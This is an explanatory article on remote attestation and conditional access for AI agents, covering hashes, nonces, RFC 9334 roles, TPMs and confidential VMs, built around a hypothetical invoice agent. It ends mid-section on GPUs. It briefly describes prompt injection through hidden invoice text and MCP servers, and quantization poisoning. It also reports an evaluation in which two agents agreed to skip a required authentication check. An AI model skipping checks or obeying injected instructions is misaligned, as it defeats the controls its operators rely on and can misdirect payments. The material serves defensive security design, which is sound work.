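# Attestation of AI system configuration and conditional access for AI agents

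## How remote attestation and conditional access work

In remote attestation, one computer system gives another checkable information about what it is running. Conditional access is a rule that grants, limits or refuses access according to conditions checked at the time of the request. Both come from computer security, where a company might use them to keep a laptop with altered software off its network. An organisation can combine them to require an AI agent to prove which model, instructions and tools it runs before it receives data, credentials or permission to act.

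An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, describes a loop of perceiving, planning and acting, in which the agent calls outside tools that may read sensitive data or change the state of other systems. The document is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The draft also notes that an agent's configuration (the choice of model, the prompt template and the tools switched on) can change while the program file stays the same, and that it usually changes more often than the underlying firmware and operating system.

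Standards bodies have only begun to work out how to control AI agents' access. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what information an agent's identity should contain and how to limit an agent to the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will take. Their proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. By June 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) had published a summary of the replies and was still collecting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

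### The invoice agent

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an agent that pays its suppliers' invoices. The agent's model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training. The agent also has a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user input. These instructions are to pay only invoices that match a purchase order and to pass anything above €10,000 to a person. The agent has three tools, which open invoices from a mailbox, query the accounts database, and send payment orders to the bank. It now requests access to the accounts database, which holds every supplier's bank details.

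The company can already identify the agent making a request, because the agent holds a digital certificate in its own name. But that certificate stays valid even if someone deletes the sentence about purchase orders or swaps the model for a retrained copy. Mihalcea describes this gap for network connections in general, where a compromised machine can present a valid certificate and stay trusted by every system it connects to.

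### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Remote attestation requires the agent's machine to report what it is running in a form that a stranger can check. Three cryptographic techniques make this possible.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. According to NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the file is one byte or many gigabytes. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that changing one bit of the input gives a radically different result. The company can therefore record the 64-character hash of the invoice agent's model, and if anyone alters a single weight, a new hash of the file will not match. In attestation, a hash recorded for this purpose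 is called a measurement.

A hash shows that two files differ, but not how much the difference matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the measurement as thoroughly as removing the €10,000 limit does.

A hash is only a string, so a tampered agent could send the approved one. Digital signatures address this problem. The signer holds a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact message. Any alteration makes the check fail. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a device has its own built-in key pair, the vendor supplies a certificate for that key, and the device signs its claims and sends them with the certificate. This works only if the software under examination can't access the private key, so trusted hardware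 keeps the key out of its reach.

A signature stays valid even after the configuration it describes has changed, so an attacker could record the agent's accurate report on Monday, change the prompt on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. To prevent this replay, the checking side issues a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the agent's machine includes it among the claims it signs. If the report contains the right nonce, the machine must have signed it after the nonce was issued. The measurements in the report may still be older than the nonce, which matters in practice.

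### Roles and messages in RFC 9334

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for remote attestation. The IETF published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document that prescribes no data format or protocol. Its neutral terms are useful because chip makers such as Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own formats.

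Remote attestation has three main roles, with others supporting them. The attester is the system whose state is being checked, here the machine running the invoice agent. The verifier compares the attester's evidence with what it should contain and issues a result. The relying party uses that result to make a decision. In the example, the relying party is a gateway, a program that allows or refuses requests to the accounts database.

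| Message | Produced by | Used by | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Attester | Verifier | Signed measurements of the model, system prompt, tools and code |
| Reference values | Reference value provider | Verifier | The measurements that the approved components should have |
| Endorsement | Endorser, typically a manufacturer | Verifier | The chip maker's certificate for the signing key |
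| Appraisal policy for evidence | Verifier's owner | Verifier | The security team's rule that every measurement must match |
| Attestation result | Verifier | Relying party | A signed statement that the agent complies, with an expiry time |
| Appraisal policy for attestation results | Relying party's owner | Relying party | The accounts department's rule on what a compliant agent may read |

Different people can be responsible for the two policies in the table. The security team decides which configurations count as approved, and the accounts department decides what an approved agent may do with the department's data. Because the verifier handles the differences between chip makers' evidence, the gateway needs the verifier's public key but doesn't need to understand each kind of evidence. One machine may fill several roles. The verifier can compare evidence against a single hash, a set of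 accepted values, or a range.

An agent can't be trusted to measure itself, because a program that hashes itself can report whatever its author likes. Birkholz and colleagues therefore separate the attesting environment, which collects and signs claims, from the target environment, which the claims describe. On a real machine, these environments are layered. In their example, start-up code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel before starting that. The kernel could then measure an application. For the invoice agent, the chain would have to continue through the agent's program to the weights, the prompt and the list of tools.

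The chain works because each component is measured before it runs. A corrupted bootloader could report a false measurement of the kernel, but the code below it has already recorded the bootloader's measurement where the bootloader cannot alter it. The verifier detects that this measurement doesn't match the expected value and has no reason to accept anything the bootloader reported afterwards. Nothing measures the first component, called the root of trust, so the verifier has only the manufacturer's endorsement of it.

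### The passport and background-check models

The parties can exchange evidence and results in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to multiple relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result directly.

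Mihalcea recommends background checks where freshness matters most, and passports where many services need the result or where the relying party cannot reach the verifier. Background checks are less private because the verifier learns which systems are dealing with each other and when. A passport reveals less but can become out of date. One agent can use both methods. The invoice agent, for example, might reasonably carry a passport for looking up exchange rates and go through a background check before it sees anyone's bank details.

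Neither route specifies what an agent's evidence should contain. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes a standard token for this evidence, but the proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, not an agreed standard.

### One complete exchange

Suppose the company chooses the background-check model for the accounts database. First, the company's reviewers approve the agent's components and load their measurements into the verifier as reference values. The verifier also stores the chip maker's public key, and the gateway stores the verifier's public key. The exchange then runs as follows.

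1. The agent connects to the gateway, presents its certificate and asks to read supplier records.
2. The gateway asks the verifier for a nonce and passes it to the agent's machine.
3. The attesting environment on that machine gathers the measurements of the firmware, operating system, agent code, model, system prompt and tools, adds the nonce and signs everything.
4. The agent sends this evidence to the gateway, which forwards it to the verifier.
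5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's endorsement, checks that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares each measurement with its reference value.
6. The verifier signs a result, "compliant, valid for five minutes", and returns it to the gateway.
7. The gateway checks the verifier's signature, applies the accounts department's policy and issues an access token, a short-lived credential that lets the agent read supplier records and nothing else.

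If someone had deleted the line about purchase orders, the prompt's measurement would have failed at step 5. The gateway would have refused the request, and the company could have sent the agent for repair.

The timing takes more care than the list suggests. The verifier first asks whether the evidence itself is fresh, by looking at how long its nonce has been out. If two seconds passed between issuing the nonce and appraising the evidence, and the policy allows sixty, the evidence passes. But hashing a large model file takes a while, and the machine may have done it once, at start-up, ten minutes before signing. Birkholz and colleagues give the test for the age of the measured value:

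(time of appraisal − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

The first bracket uses the verifier's clock and the second uses the attester's, so the two clocks don't have to agree. Here the sum is 2 + 600 = 602 seconds, about ten times the limit. The company must either measure the model again for each request or accept an older measurement. The attester also reports the 600 seconds itself, so the verifier can use that figure only if it has reason to trust the attester's reports of this kind.

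The gateway does not have the exact time the verifier issued the result, so it counts the five minutes from when it forwarded the evidence. Because it must forward the evidence before the verifier can issue a result, any error makes it stop too early.

Synchronised clocks and signed timestamps would save a message or two, but many trusted execution environments (hardware-isolated areas that run sensitive code) have no reliable clock of their own. Another option is to broadcast numbers to everyone at intervals instead of using individual nonces. This scales well, but an attacker who can delay the broadcasts can make stale evidence look current.

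Even a fresh nonce does not stop a tampered agent from passing the nonce to a healthy machine, collecting that machine's validly signed evidence and presenting it as its own. Mihalcea therefore asks that evidence be cryptographically bound to the connection it arrives on, and cites a high-severity vulnerability catalogued in 2026 as an example of what can happen without this binding.

### From a result to an access decision

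Even a correct attestation result protects nothing until some system acts on it. The Trusted Computing Group points out that results have no effect on security if they go into a log that nobody reads. Conditional access is the step that acts on them. Microsoft's *What is Conditional Access?* describes policies as if-then statements that combine signals, such as the user, location, device and estimated risk, to decide whether to block or grant access, perhaps on the condition that the device complies with company rules. Administrators can also apply policies to agents, a feature that Microsoft labels a preview. Microsoft's list of common signals includes the agent's identity but not the model or system prompt that the agent runs.

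A single request often raises three separate questions. Authentication establishes who is asking, attestation establishes what is running, and authorisation determines what the requester may do. A request could pass any two of these checks and fail the third. If the invoice agent has a valid certificate but its prompt has been altered, it fails attestation. A stranger could download the same open-weight model, copy the prompt and tools, and produce matching measurements, but should fail authentication because the copy isn't the company's agent. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that a company wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. If the genuine agent, in its approved state, asks for the payroll, the authorisation check should refuse it.

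How often to check is a separate choice. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide for organisations that no longer assume their internal network is safe, advises evaluating each access request individually and granting the least privilege the task needs. In its design, a policy decision point decides whether to grant the request, and a policy enforcement point allows or blocks access to the resource. The guide compares this arrangement to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is treated as trusted and can move freely among the gates. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible. In the invoice example, this is a reason to put the gateway directly in front of the database.

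### The argument for giving a verified agent access

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is a quality of the other system, while trust is a choice that someone makes about it. Attestation yields information about the quality; the accounts department still has to make the choice. What would justify it in choosing to trust the invoice agent? The case rests on five premises:

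1. The measured configuration covers what determines the agent's behaviour.
2. The evidence is true.
3. No route to the resource avoids the access decision.
4. Nothing relevant changes between the check and the action.
5. The approved configuration is itself safe.

Therefore a verified agent can safely be given access.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Coverage fails if the company measures the program and the model but omits the prompt, because the agent can then lose its payment limit and still match every reference value. Inputs are harder to classify. A supplier's invoice may contain hidden text telling the agent to send the money to a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. If the invoice counts among the things that determine behaviour, no measurement taken beforehand can cover it. Otherwise, the argument depends on premise 5, and "safe" must mean safe for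 every invoice that might arrive.

Evidence can be trusted to be true only if the agent cannot reach the signing key or alter the attesting environment. An attacker who obtains the key, perhaps at the factory where the manufacturer installs it, can sign any measurements. Tampering with the verifier is equally damaging, because an attacker who adds a new reference value to it can get a hostile configuration approved without forging anything.

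Premise 3 concerns the infrastructure around the agent. An old database password in a configuration file would let an altered agent bypass the gateway and let the verified agent exceed the read access it was given.

Birkholz and colleagues concede that an attester's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence, so requiring recent evidence reduces the risk that it is out of date but does not remove it. Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, expect an agent's models, tools and policies to change often and unpredictably during a long connection. Mihalcea would require new evidence just before a high-impact step such as initiating a payment, and knows of no current system that can guarantee that every change to a running configuration stays within an agreed policy.

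Unlike the other premises, the last one gets no support from attestation. A matching measurement proves that the agent runs what the reviewers approved, but the reviewers may have been wrong to approve it. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and leave it to whoever sets the policy to define "good". The Trusted Computing Group holds that a software hash is meaningful only when it can be traced to something real, such as an audit of the code. An auditor can read the invoice agent's code, its prompt and the definitions of its three tools, but the model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do with the next invoice.

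## What belongs to an AI agent's configuration

Before the company can measure the invoice agent, it has to decide which components make up the agent. Premise 1, that the measured configuration covers what determines the agent's behaviour, is false if the company leaves out any component that affects that behaviour.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of identity that people often confuse. Model identity belongs to the trained weights and their architecture. Agent identity comes from one deployment's system prompt, persona and tools. Workload identity identifies a single running process, and delegated identity is the authority that a person or organisation has given the agent. Two copies of the same weights share a model identity even if different prompts make them behave differently. According to the paper, most identity-related vulnerabilities arise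 at the agent level, because someone can inject instructions or abuse a tool without touching the model.

Ordinary credentials mostly identify a workload, meaning a running piece of software. SPIFFE, a standard for this, gives each process a short-lived certificate after checking some of the process's properties. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a proposed taxonomy for governing machine identities, argues that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model. For example, if the invoice agent's program loads its weights from a separate disk, an attacker can replace the weights without changing anything the issuer examined. An issuer could close this gap by requiring a measurement of the weights before issuing the certificate, so the weakness is not inherent to certificates.

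### The inventory

| Component | Can the company hash it? | Who holds it | Who can supply a reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if it has the files | The company for an open-weight model, the provider for a hosted one | The model's publisher |
| Numerical precision | Yes, through the converted file or the setting that converts on loading | Whoever runs the model | Whoever made or approved the conversion |
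| Fine-tuned adapter | Yes, if it has the file | Whoever runs the model | The team that trained it |
| Inference code and sampling settings | Yes, if it runs the model | Whoever runs the model | The software's publisher for the code, the company's reviewers for the settings |
| System prompt | Yes | The company | The company's reviewers |
| Tool definitions | Yes, as the text the model receives | The company or the tool's operator | The company's reviewers |
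| Tool code | Only where the company runs it | The tool's operator | The tool's developer |
| Safeguards | Yes for local code and rules, no for a hosted filter | The company or the filter's provider | The safeguard's developer |
| Memory | Yes, but only a snapshot such as the starting contents | Usually the company | The company's reviewers, for the starting contents |
| Credentials | Yes, but a record of issuer and scope is more useful | The agent's machine or a secrets store | The system that issued them |
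| Host software | Yes, on its own machines | The company or its cloud provider | Hardware and software vendors |

A fine-tuned adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for one task, that the software adds to the main model's weights. For a matrix W in the model, the software computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices from the adapter's file. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4%. These additions can change how the agent treats invoices, but they are stored in a separate file, so the main model's hash stays the same.

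Sampling settings also affect an agent's behavior from outside the weights. A model gives each possible next word a score z, and the software picks a word with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose the agent has an invoice that it should pass to a person, and it is choosing between "escalate" and "pay", with "escalate" scoring two points higher. It picks "pay" 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, just under 2% at 0.5, and 27% at 2. Changing one number in a settings file can therefore greatly change how often the agent makes the wrong choice, even if the weights and the prompt stay the same. The example also shows a limit on premise 1, because at any temperature above zero even a complete configuration determines only the probability of each action.

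Each tool has code that does the work and a text definition that describes to the model what the tool does and how to call it. The company needs to measure both. It can hash the program that sends payment orders, but not the bank's software that receives them. Many agents reach outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an MCP server can insert instructions into an agent's context at runtime, so a hash of the server's address would prove very little about the instructions the agent receives.

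The usefulness of measuring a safeguard depends on where the safeguard is implemented. While the €10,000 limit is in the system prompt, the company can prove that the model received it, but the model may still not follow it. If the company moves the limit into the payment tool's code, a measurement of that code covers a rule that the model cannot override.

Memory is harder to attest because it changes as the agent works. The same survey lists memory initialisation (the contents at start-up) as a component, and a hash can identify those contents. Later additions need separate controls.

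Credentials determine what an agent can reach. Two otherwise identical agents have different access if one holds a token for reading a database and the other holds one for sending payments. The configuration should record who issued each credential, which resource it covers and when it expires. The secret itself should stay out of the measured files, because each routine replacement would change their hash. NIST warned in August 2026 that API keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

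### Wording, meaning and the hash

The invoice agent's prompt contains the sentence "Pay only invoices that match a purchase order." Deleting "only" leaves an instruction to pay matching invoices but none about the rest, while changing "invoices" to "bills" doesn't change the meaning. Either edit should change about 60 of the 64 hexadecimal characters in the prompt's SHA-256 hash, because the output behaves like a random draw and each character has a 1 in 16 chance of staying the same. Since both edits change the hash to a similar degree, the verifier can't tell from the hash which one is harmful.

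The length of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes the prompt's meaning. Adding one zero turns €10,000 into €100,000, while a translator could rewrite the whole prompt in German without intending to change what it means.

It is safer to treat two wordings of a prompt as two configurations, and approve each after testing, than to have a second language model judge whether they mean the same thing. Access would then depend on that model's judgement, which an attacker could try to fool with a carefully worded prompt. A person may also read "bills" and "invoices" as equivalent, but the agent's model receives two different inputs, and the reviewers tested only one of them.

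The company can still avoid pointless mismatches. If its program inserts today's date into the prompt, the hash of the finished text changes every day, so the company should measure the template and the code that fills it in. Messous and colleagues compute their hashes over a canonical serialisation, a single agreed way of writing given content as bytes, which removes accidental differences such as the order of fields in a file. For tool definitions, this works only if the model also receives the canonical version, because otherwise two texts that the model processes differently could share one hash.

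### One model at two precisions

Engineers often shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. In a simple version, the software divides each weight w by a step size s and keeps the nearest whole number, q = round(w/s). With a step size of 0.01, the weights 0.1234 and 0.1249 both become 12, which the software later converts back to 0.12. Nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded copy, so a verifier that has only the publisher's hash of the original model can't tell whether the copy was made from that model.

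The company can, however, start from the publisher's file. It checks the file, converts it with a fixed version of the conversion software, and records the hash of the result as a new reference value. If the conversion always gives identical output, anyone with the original can repeat it. This shows that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the IETF, lists "quantization poisoning" among the incidents behind the proposal. In this attack, someone prepares a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after quantisation. The reviewers therefore need to test the copy that will run.

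Sometimes the software converts the weights to another precision while loading them, without changing the file on disk. Messous and colleagues advise hashing the serialised model file rather than the numbers in memory. That hash would be the same for both precisions, so the company would have to measure the loading code and its precision setting to tell them apart.

### A hosted model known only by its name

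If the company replaces its open-weight model with a commercial one that it reaches over the internet under a product name, it no longer has a file to hash. Messous and colleagues suggest that the agent's evidence include a model identifier, which the verifier matches against an endorsement from the provider. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes a certificate in which the provider binds that identifier to a versioned endpoint, a network address reserved for one release.

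Under either scheme the company relies on the provider's word, as the survey acknowledges. The version number is still worth insisting on, because a provider can change the weights, the precision or the filters without changing the product name. A certificate for one release at least commits the provider to a specific claim. But premise 1 is now much weaker, because the company can measure its prompt, its tools and its own code but must trust the provider about the model.

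### Signed models, bills of materials and registries

The company's reviewers can record reference values for the prompt and the tool definitions when they approve the text. The team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that uses it, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, so reference values for the model usually have to come from outside the company.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way for publishers to supply these reference values. A large model usually comes as many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing program hashes every file and writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash.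 The publisher then signs the whole manifest. To check a download, the company recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. If everything matches, the hashes in the manifest can serve as reference values.

Publishers can sign a model with an ordinary certificate, a bare key or Sigstore, an open-source service that ties a signature to an account at an identity provider. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives commands for checking Sigstore signatures, in which the person checking a model names the expected signer and identity provider. This matters because a valid signature from an unknown signer is useless as a reference.

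Adoption of model signing has begun, mostly among publishers. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and Google (2025) announced plans to build signing into the upload process of model hubs. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, is still labelled "alpha".

A bill of materials is broader and lists a product's components so that users can check them for known flaws. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners updated the baseline for ordinary software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Two months earlier the G7 (2026) had issued a counterpart for AI systems, which its members' cybersecurity agencies wrote with the European Commission. The G7 guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe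 and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

Such a list describes what should be present. It can supply reference values only if it includes hashes and someone the verifier trusts has signed it. Sharif objects that the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, record a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) goes further in a case study, using software to capture records of an agent's system and seal them with keys held in hardware. The system includes downloaded models, version-controlled prompt templates, tool connectors and searchable document indices.

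Even a sealed inventory can omit the agent's permissions. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that existing formats represent these weakly or not at all. A bill of materials for the invoice agent could list every library in the payment tool but omit whether the tool can send €100 or €1 million.

The verifier also needs a place to look up values. Messous and colleagues recommend a secure catalogue of model hashes, and identifiers that come only from trusted namespaces, such as a known publisher's domain. Kurtz and Krawiecka say a company should keep a registry of its agents, listing each one's owner, purpose and access rights, before it attempts hardware attestation. They see no governance value in attesting an unregistered agent.

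### Draft standards for an agent's evidence

The draft by Messous and colleagues has fields for the hashes of the model and its input policy, and for a reference to a bill of materials. An agent that uses several models can report each in a nested token, and if one part fails, the whole fails unless the deployment's policy allows an exception. But the draft leaves prompts and tools for "the future", and the company is likely to edit those parts of the invoice agent most often. The February 2026 version was set to expire on 27 August.

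*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), another individual's draft, builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting software limited access. Under this proposal, an attester tells the server that issues access tokens which platform, model and runtime environment an agent instance uses. The IETF's attestation working group has a more general draft on reporting "measured components"; IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists version 12, dated February 2026. A prompt file could presumably count as a measured component.

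NIST is at an earlier stage. In a concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should stay fixed or vary with the task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware or software. Booth and three co-authors followed up on 27 October 2026 with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: every agent gets an identity traceable to whoever launched it, its access stays minimal and revocable, and its permissions stay separate from what it decides to try. NIST accepts that current standards do not fully meet all ten. According to Biometric Update's conference report *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, what evidence to require of agents, and when, remains unsettled.

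### Attesting what an agent can do

Kurtz and Krawiecka think that, besides an agent's code, a relying party needs to verify which tools the agent can call, which classes of data it may see and what limits apply to it. They call this capability attestation and suggest providing it through signed statements attached to the agent's identity document.

Huang (2025), in *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, had already drafted such statements for the IETF. An agent's token could list abilities such as accessing the web and running code, constraints such as a maximum temperature of 0.8, and an endorsement from a certifying body. The draft has since expired.

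Anyone with the prompt can recompute its hash, but a statement such as "may not see personal data" can't be checked that way. A signature shows who made the statement, which holds only if some component enforces it. Messous and colleagues present their draft as an alternative based on verifiable claims instead of abstract capabilities, but it also has a field for "high-level functions" and another for the addresses an agent may call. The address restriction is easier to enforce and verify, because the company can configure its network to block every other address and then measure that configuration.

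The agent's model shouldn't enforce the agent's policies. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an evaluation by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents had a policy of authenticating each other. In one run, both agents agreed to skip one of the two checks. The researchers concluded that the models had treated the policy as negotiable. One run can't show how common this is, but it does show that instructing a model to authenticate doesn't guarantee that it will. Kurtz and Krawiecka therefore want ordinary, deterministic software to control these checks.

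Kurtz and Krawiecka also sketch a way to measure an agent's capabilities. If an agent loads a fixed set of tools at start-up and can't add more, the first measurement can include all of them. A relying party would then know that nobody has altered the tools since they were signed and that the agent has no others in that session. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this speculative and note that the signer's endorsement is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it, and that tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, if the invoice agent's mailbox tool could send messages as well as open them, the agent could read bank details with one approved tool and email them out with another.

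### Exact hashes or publisher signatures

A drawback of exact hashes is that even harmless updates change them. After a security patch to the operating system or a corrected typo in the prompt, the agent's measurement no longer matches any value the verifier accepts, and supplier payments stop until someone adds the new one. The company may then put off updates, which would keep the agent on software with known flaws.

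Accepting both old and new component versions during an update helps, but five components with two versions each can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A single hash over the whole agent would need 32 reference values to cover them. Separate hashes for each component need only ten, but they allow all 32 combinations, of which the reviewers may have tested only two.

The usual solution is to check who published a component rather than check its exact content. For example, the verifier could accept any inference software that has the publisher's signature and a version number of 4.2 or higher. New releases then pass without anyone editing the verifier.

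This rule works well for operating systems, drivers and common libraries, where the publisher knows far more about an update than the company does. It needs the version number because otherwise an attacker could install an old release with a known flaw, and the signature would still be valid. A stolen signing key is also more damaging under this rule, since the thief can create new versions that pass, which an exact hash would reject.

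The reply is weaker for models. A publisher may sign several models with the same key, including some that the company never considered, and a genuine new release may handle invoices differently from the last one. The OMS format also did not include the model's version when Maruseac and colleagues introduced it in June 2025, though they hoped to add it. A publisher could put a version number in one of the signed files, but each verifier would have to know where to find it.

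The objection to exact hashes is much weaker for components that the company controls. The company knows about every change to its own prompt, adapter and tool definitions before the change goes live, and it chooses when to move to a new open-weight model. The system that releases a new prompt can send the new hash to the verifier once reviewers have approved the prompt. It therefore makes sense to use exact hashes for all of these components and signed version ranges for the host software underneath.

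## Evidence from trusted hardware

Premise 2, that the evidence is true, requires the signing key and the measuring code to be out of the agent's reach. Trusted hardware protects the key and can do some of the measuring. How much the evidence proves depends on the device, because each one signs a different set of facts.

### How a Trusted Platform Module records a start-up

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor, either a separate chip or a function of the main processor's firmware. It has a set of registers that software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which means that the TPM joins the old value to a new measurement m, hashes the two together and keeps the result:

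new value = H(old value ‖ m)

The registers used for start-up return to a known value, here zero, whenever the machine restarts. The record then builds up as follows.

1. The first start-up code hashes the firmware and has the TPM extend a register with the result. Each later component does the same for the next one, in the layered order that Birkholz and colleagues describe.
2. Each component also writes its measurement to an ordinary log.
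3. When a verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs the nonce together with the register values. This signed statement is a quote.
4. The verifier repeats the extensions listed in the log. If it arrives at the signed values, the log is complete and in the right order, and the verifier can compare each entry with a reference value.

If the firmware, bootloader and kernel have measurements a, b and c, the register ends up holding H(H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ b) ‖ c). Returning the register to the approved value would require finding an input that hashes to that value, so a tampered bootloader can add entries but can't remove b, and the log needs no separate protection.

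A TPM signs the values that other software sends it. It doesn't inspect memory, so a quote won't reveal that someone changed the agent's program after the kernel measured it. Nor does it hide memory from an administrator, who can still read the suppliers' bank details there. TPMs can also have bugs. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a flaw in the published reference code that could let an ordinary program read data stored in a TPM. AMD believes the flaw affects the firmware TPMs on its platforms.

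### How a confidential virtual machine measures what it loads

Companies often run agents on rented cloud computers. A hypervisor divides each physical computer into several virtual machines, and it can normally read and change everything inside them. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that encloses a whole virtual machine and keeps the hypervisor out.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from Confidential.ai, a company in this business, explains AMD's version. SEV-SNP encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects tampering with that memory. A separate security processor on the same chip manages the keys and signs the evidence.

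The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time. For each page, the security processor hashes a record containing the digest so far, the hash of the page's contents, the page's address and type, and the permissions on it:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, page hash, address, type, permissions)

The chaining resembles a TPM's, but here the security processor does the hashing itself. Moving a page or loading two pages in a different order changes the final digest, even if the contents stay the same.

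In a typical start-up, the digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line, a small initial file system and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover disks that the machine mounts later, code that it downloads, or changes made while it runs. The invoice agent's weights and prompt would normally be on one of those disks, so the digest wouldn't cover them. Certificates for running processes, which Otsuka and colleagues say authenticate "the container and not the content", have the same gap.

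The company can close the gap in two ways. It can put a root hash for the disk into the kernel's command line, which the digest covers. A Linux feature called dm-verity then checks every block it reads against a tree of hashes under that root, so an altered weights file causes a read error. Alternatively, a start-up program that the digest covers can hash the model, prompt and tool definitions, list the hashes in a manifest, and attach the manifest's hash to the signed report.

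The report has a 64-byte field for such attachments. A 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the connection's public key would fill it exactly, so a machine that also has a manifest to attach hashes all three together. Including the public key binds the report to one connection, as Mihalcea asks. But the signature proves only that the virtual machine supplied those 64 bytes. The prompt's hash in the manifest is only as reliable as the program that computed it, and the verifier has to recognise that program from the launch digest. Asad and colleagues add that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine before it requests a report can attach their own key.

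The security processor signs with a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip and from the firmware version. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one during download. A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report, so the verifier must also check that the digest and the 64 bytes are as expected, that debugging is off and that the firmware is recent enough. To know which digest to expect, the company must be able to rebuild its software byte for byte, because even one different timestamp inside a program changes the digest.

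Normally the verifier discovers a wrong image only after the machine has started. The owner can prevent such a launch by supplying a signed block with the expected digest. The security processor then will not complete the launch if the image's digest doesn't match.

### Intel TDX and AWS Nitro Enclaves

Intel's TDX also encloses a whole virtual machine, but it keeps two kinds of measurement. One register, MRTD, holds the measurement of the initial memory and stays fixed after launch. Software can extend four others, RTMR0 to RTMR3, while the machine runs, as it can with a TPM's registers. The invoice agent's loader could extend one of these four with the hashes of the weights and the prompt, and the signed values would then reflect both.

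An AWS Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer splits off from a rented virtual machine. It has no disk or network connection of its own. AWS's hypervisor measures the enclave's image and issues a signed document with separate measurements for the whole image, the kernel and the application. The document can also include a nonce, a public key and other data from the enclave. The enclave protects data from the customer's own administrators and from other software on the rented machine. The signed document gives little independent assurance about AWS, because AWS supplies the hypervisor, runs the data centre and certifies the signature. With SEV-SNP or TDX in a rented data centre, the signer is at least a different company from the host.

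### Extending the protection to a GPU

Large models do most of their arithmetic on a GPU, a processor built to do many calculations at once. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard confidential virtual machine protects only the main processor's memory, which leaves the weights and results on the GPU exposed to the hypervisor.

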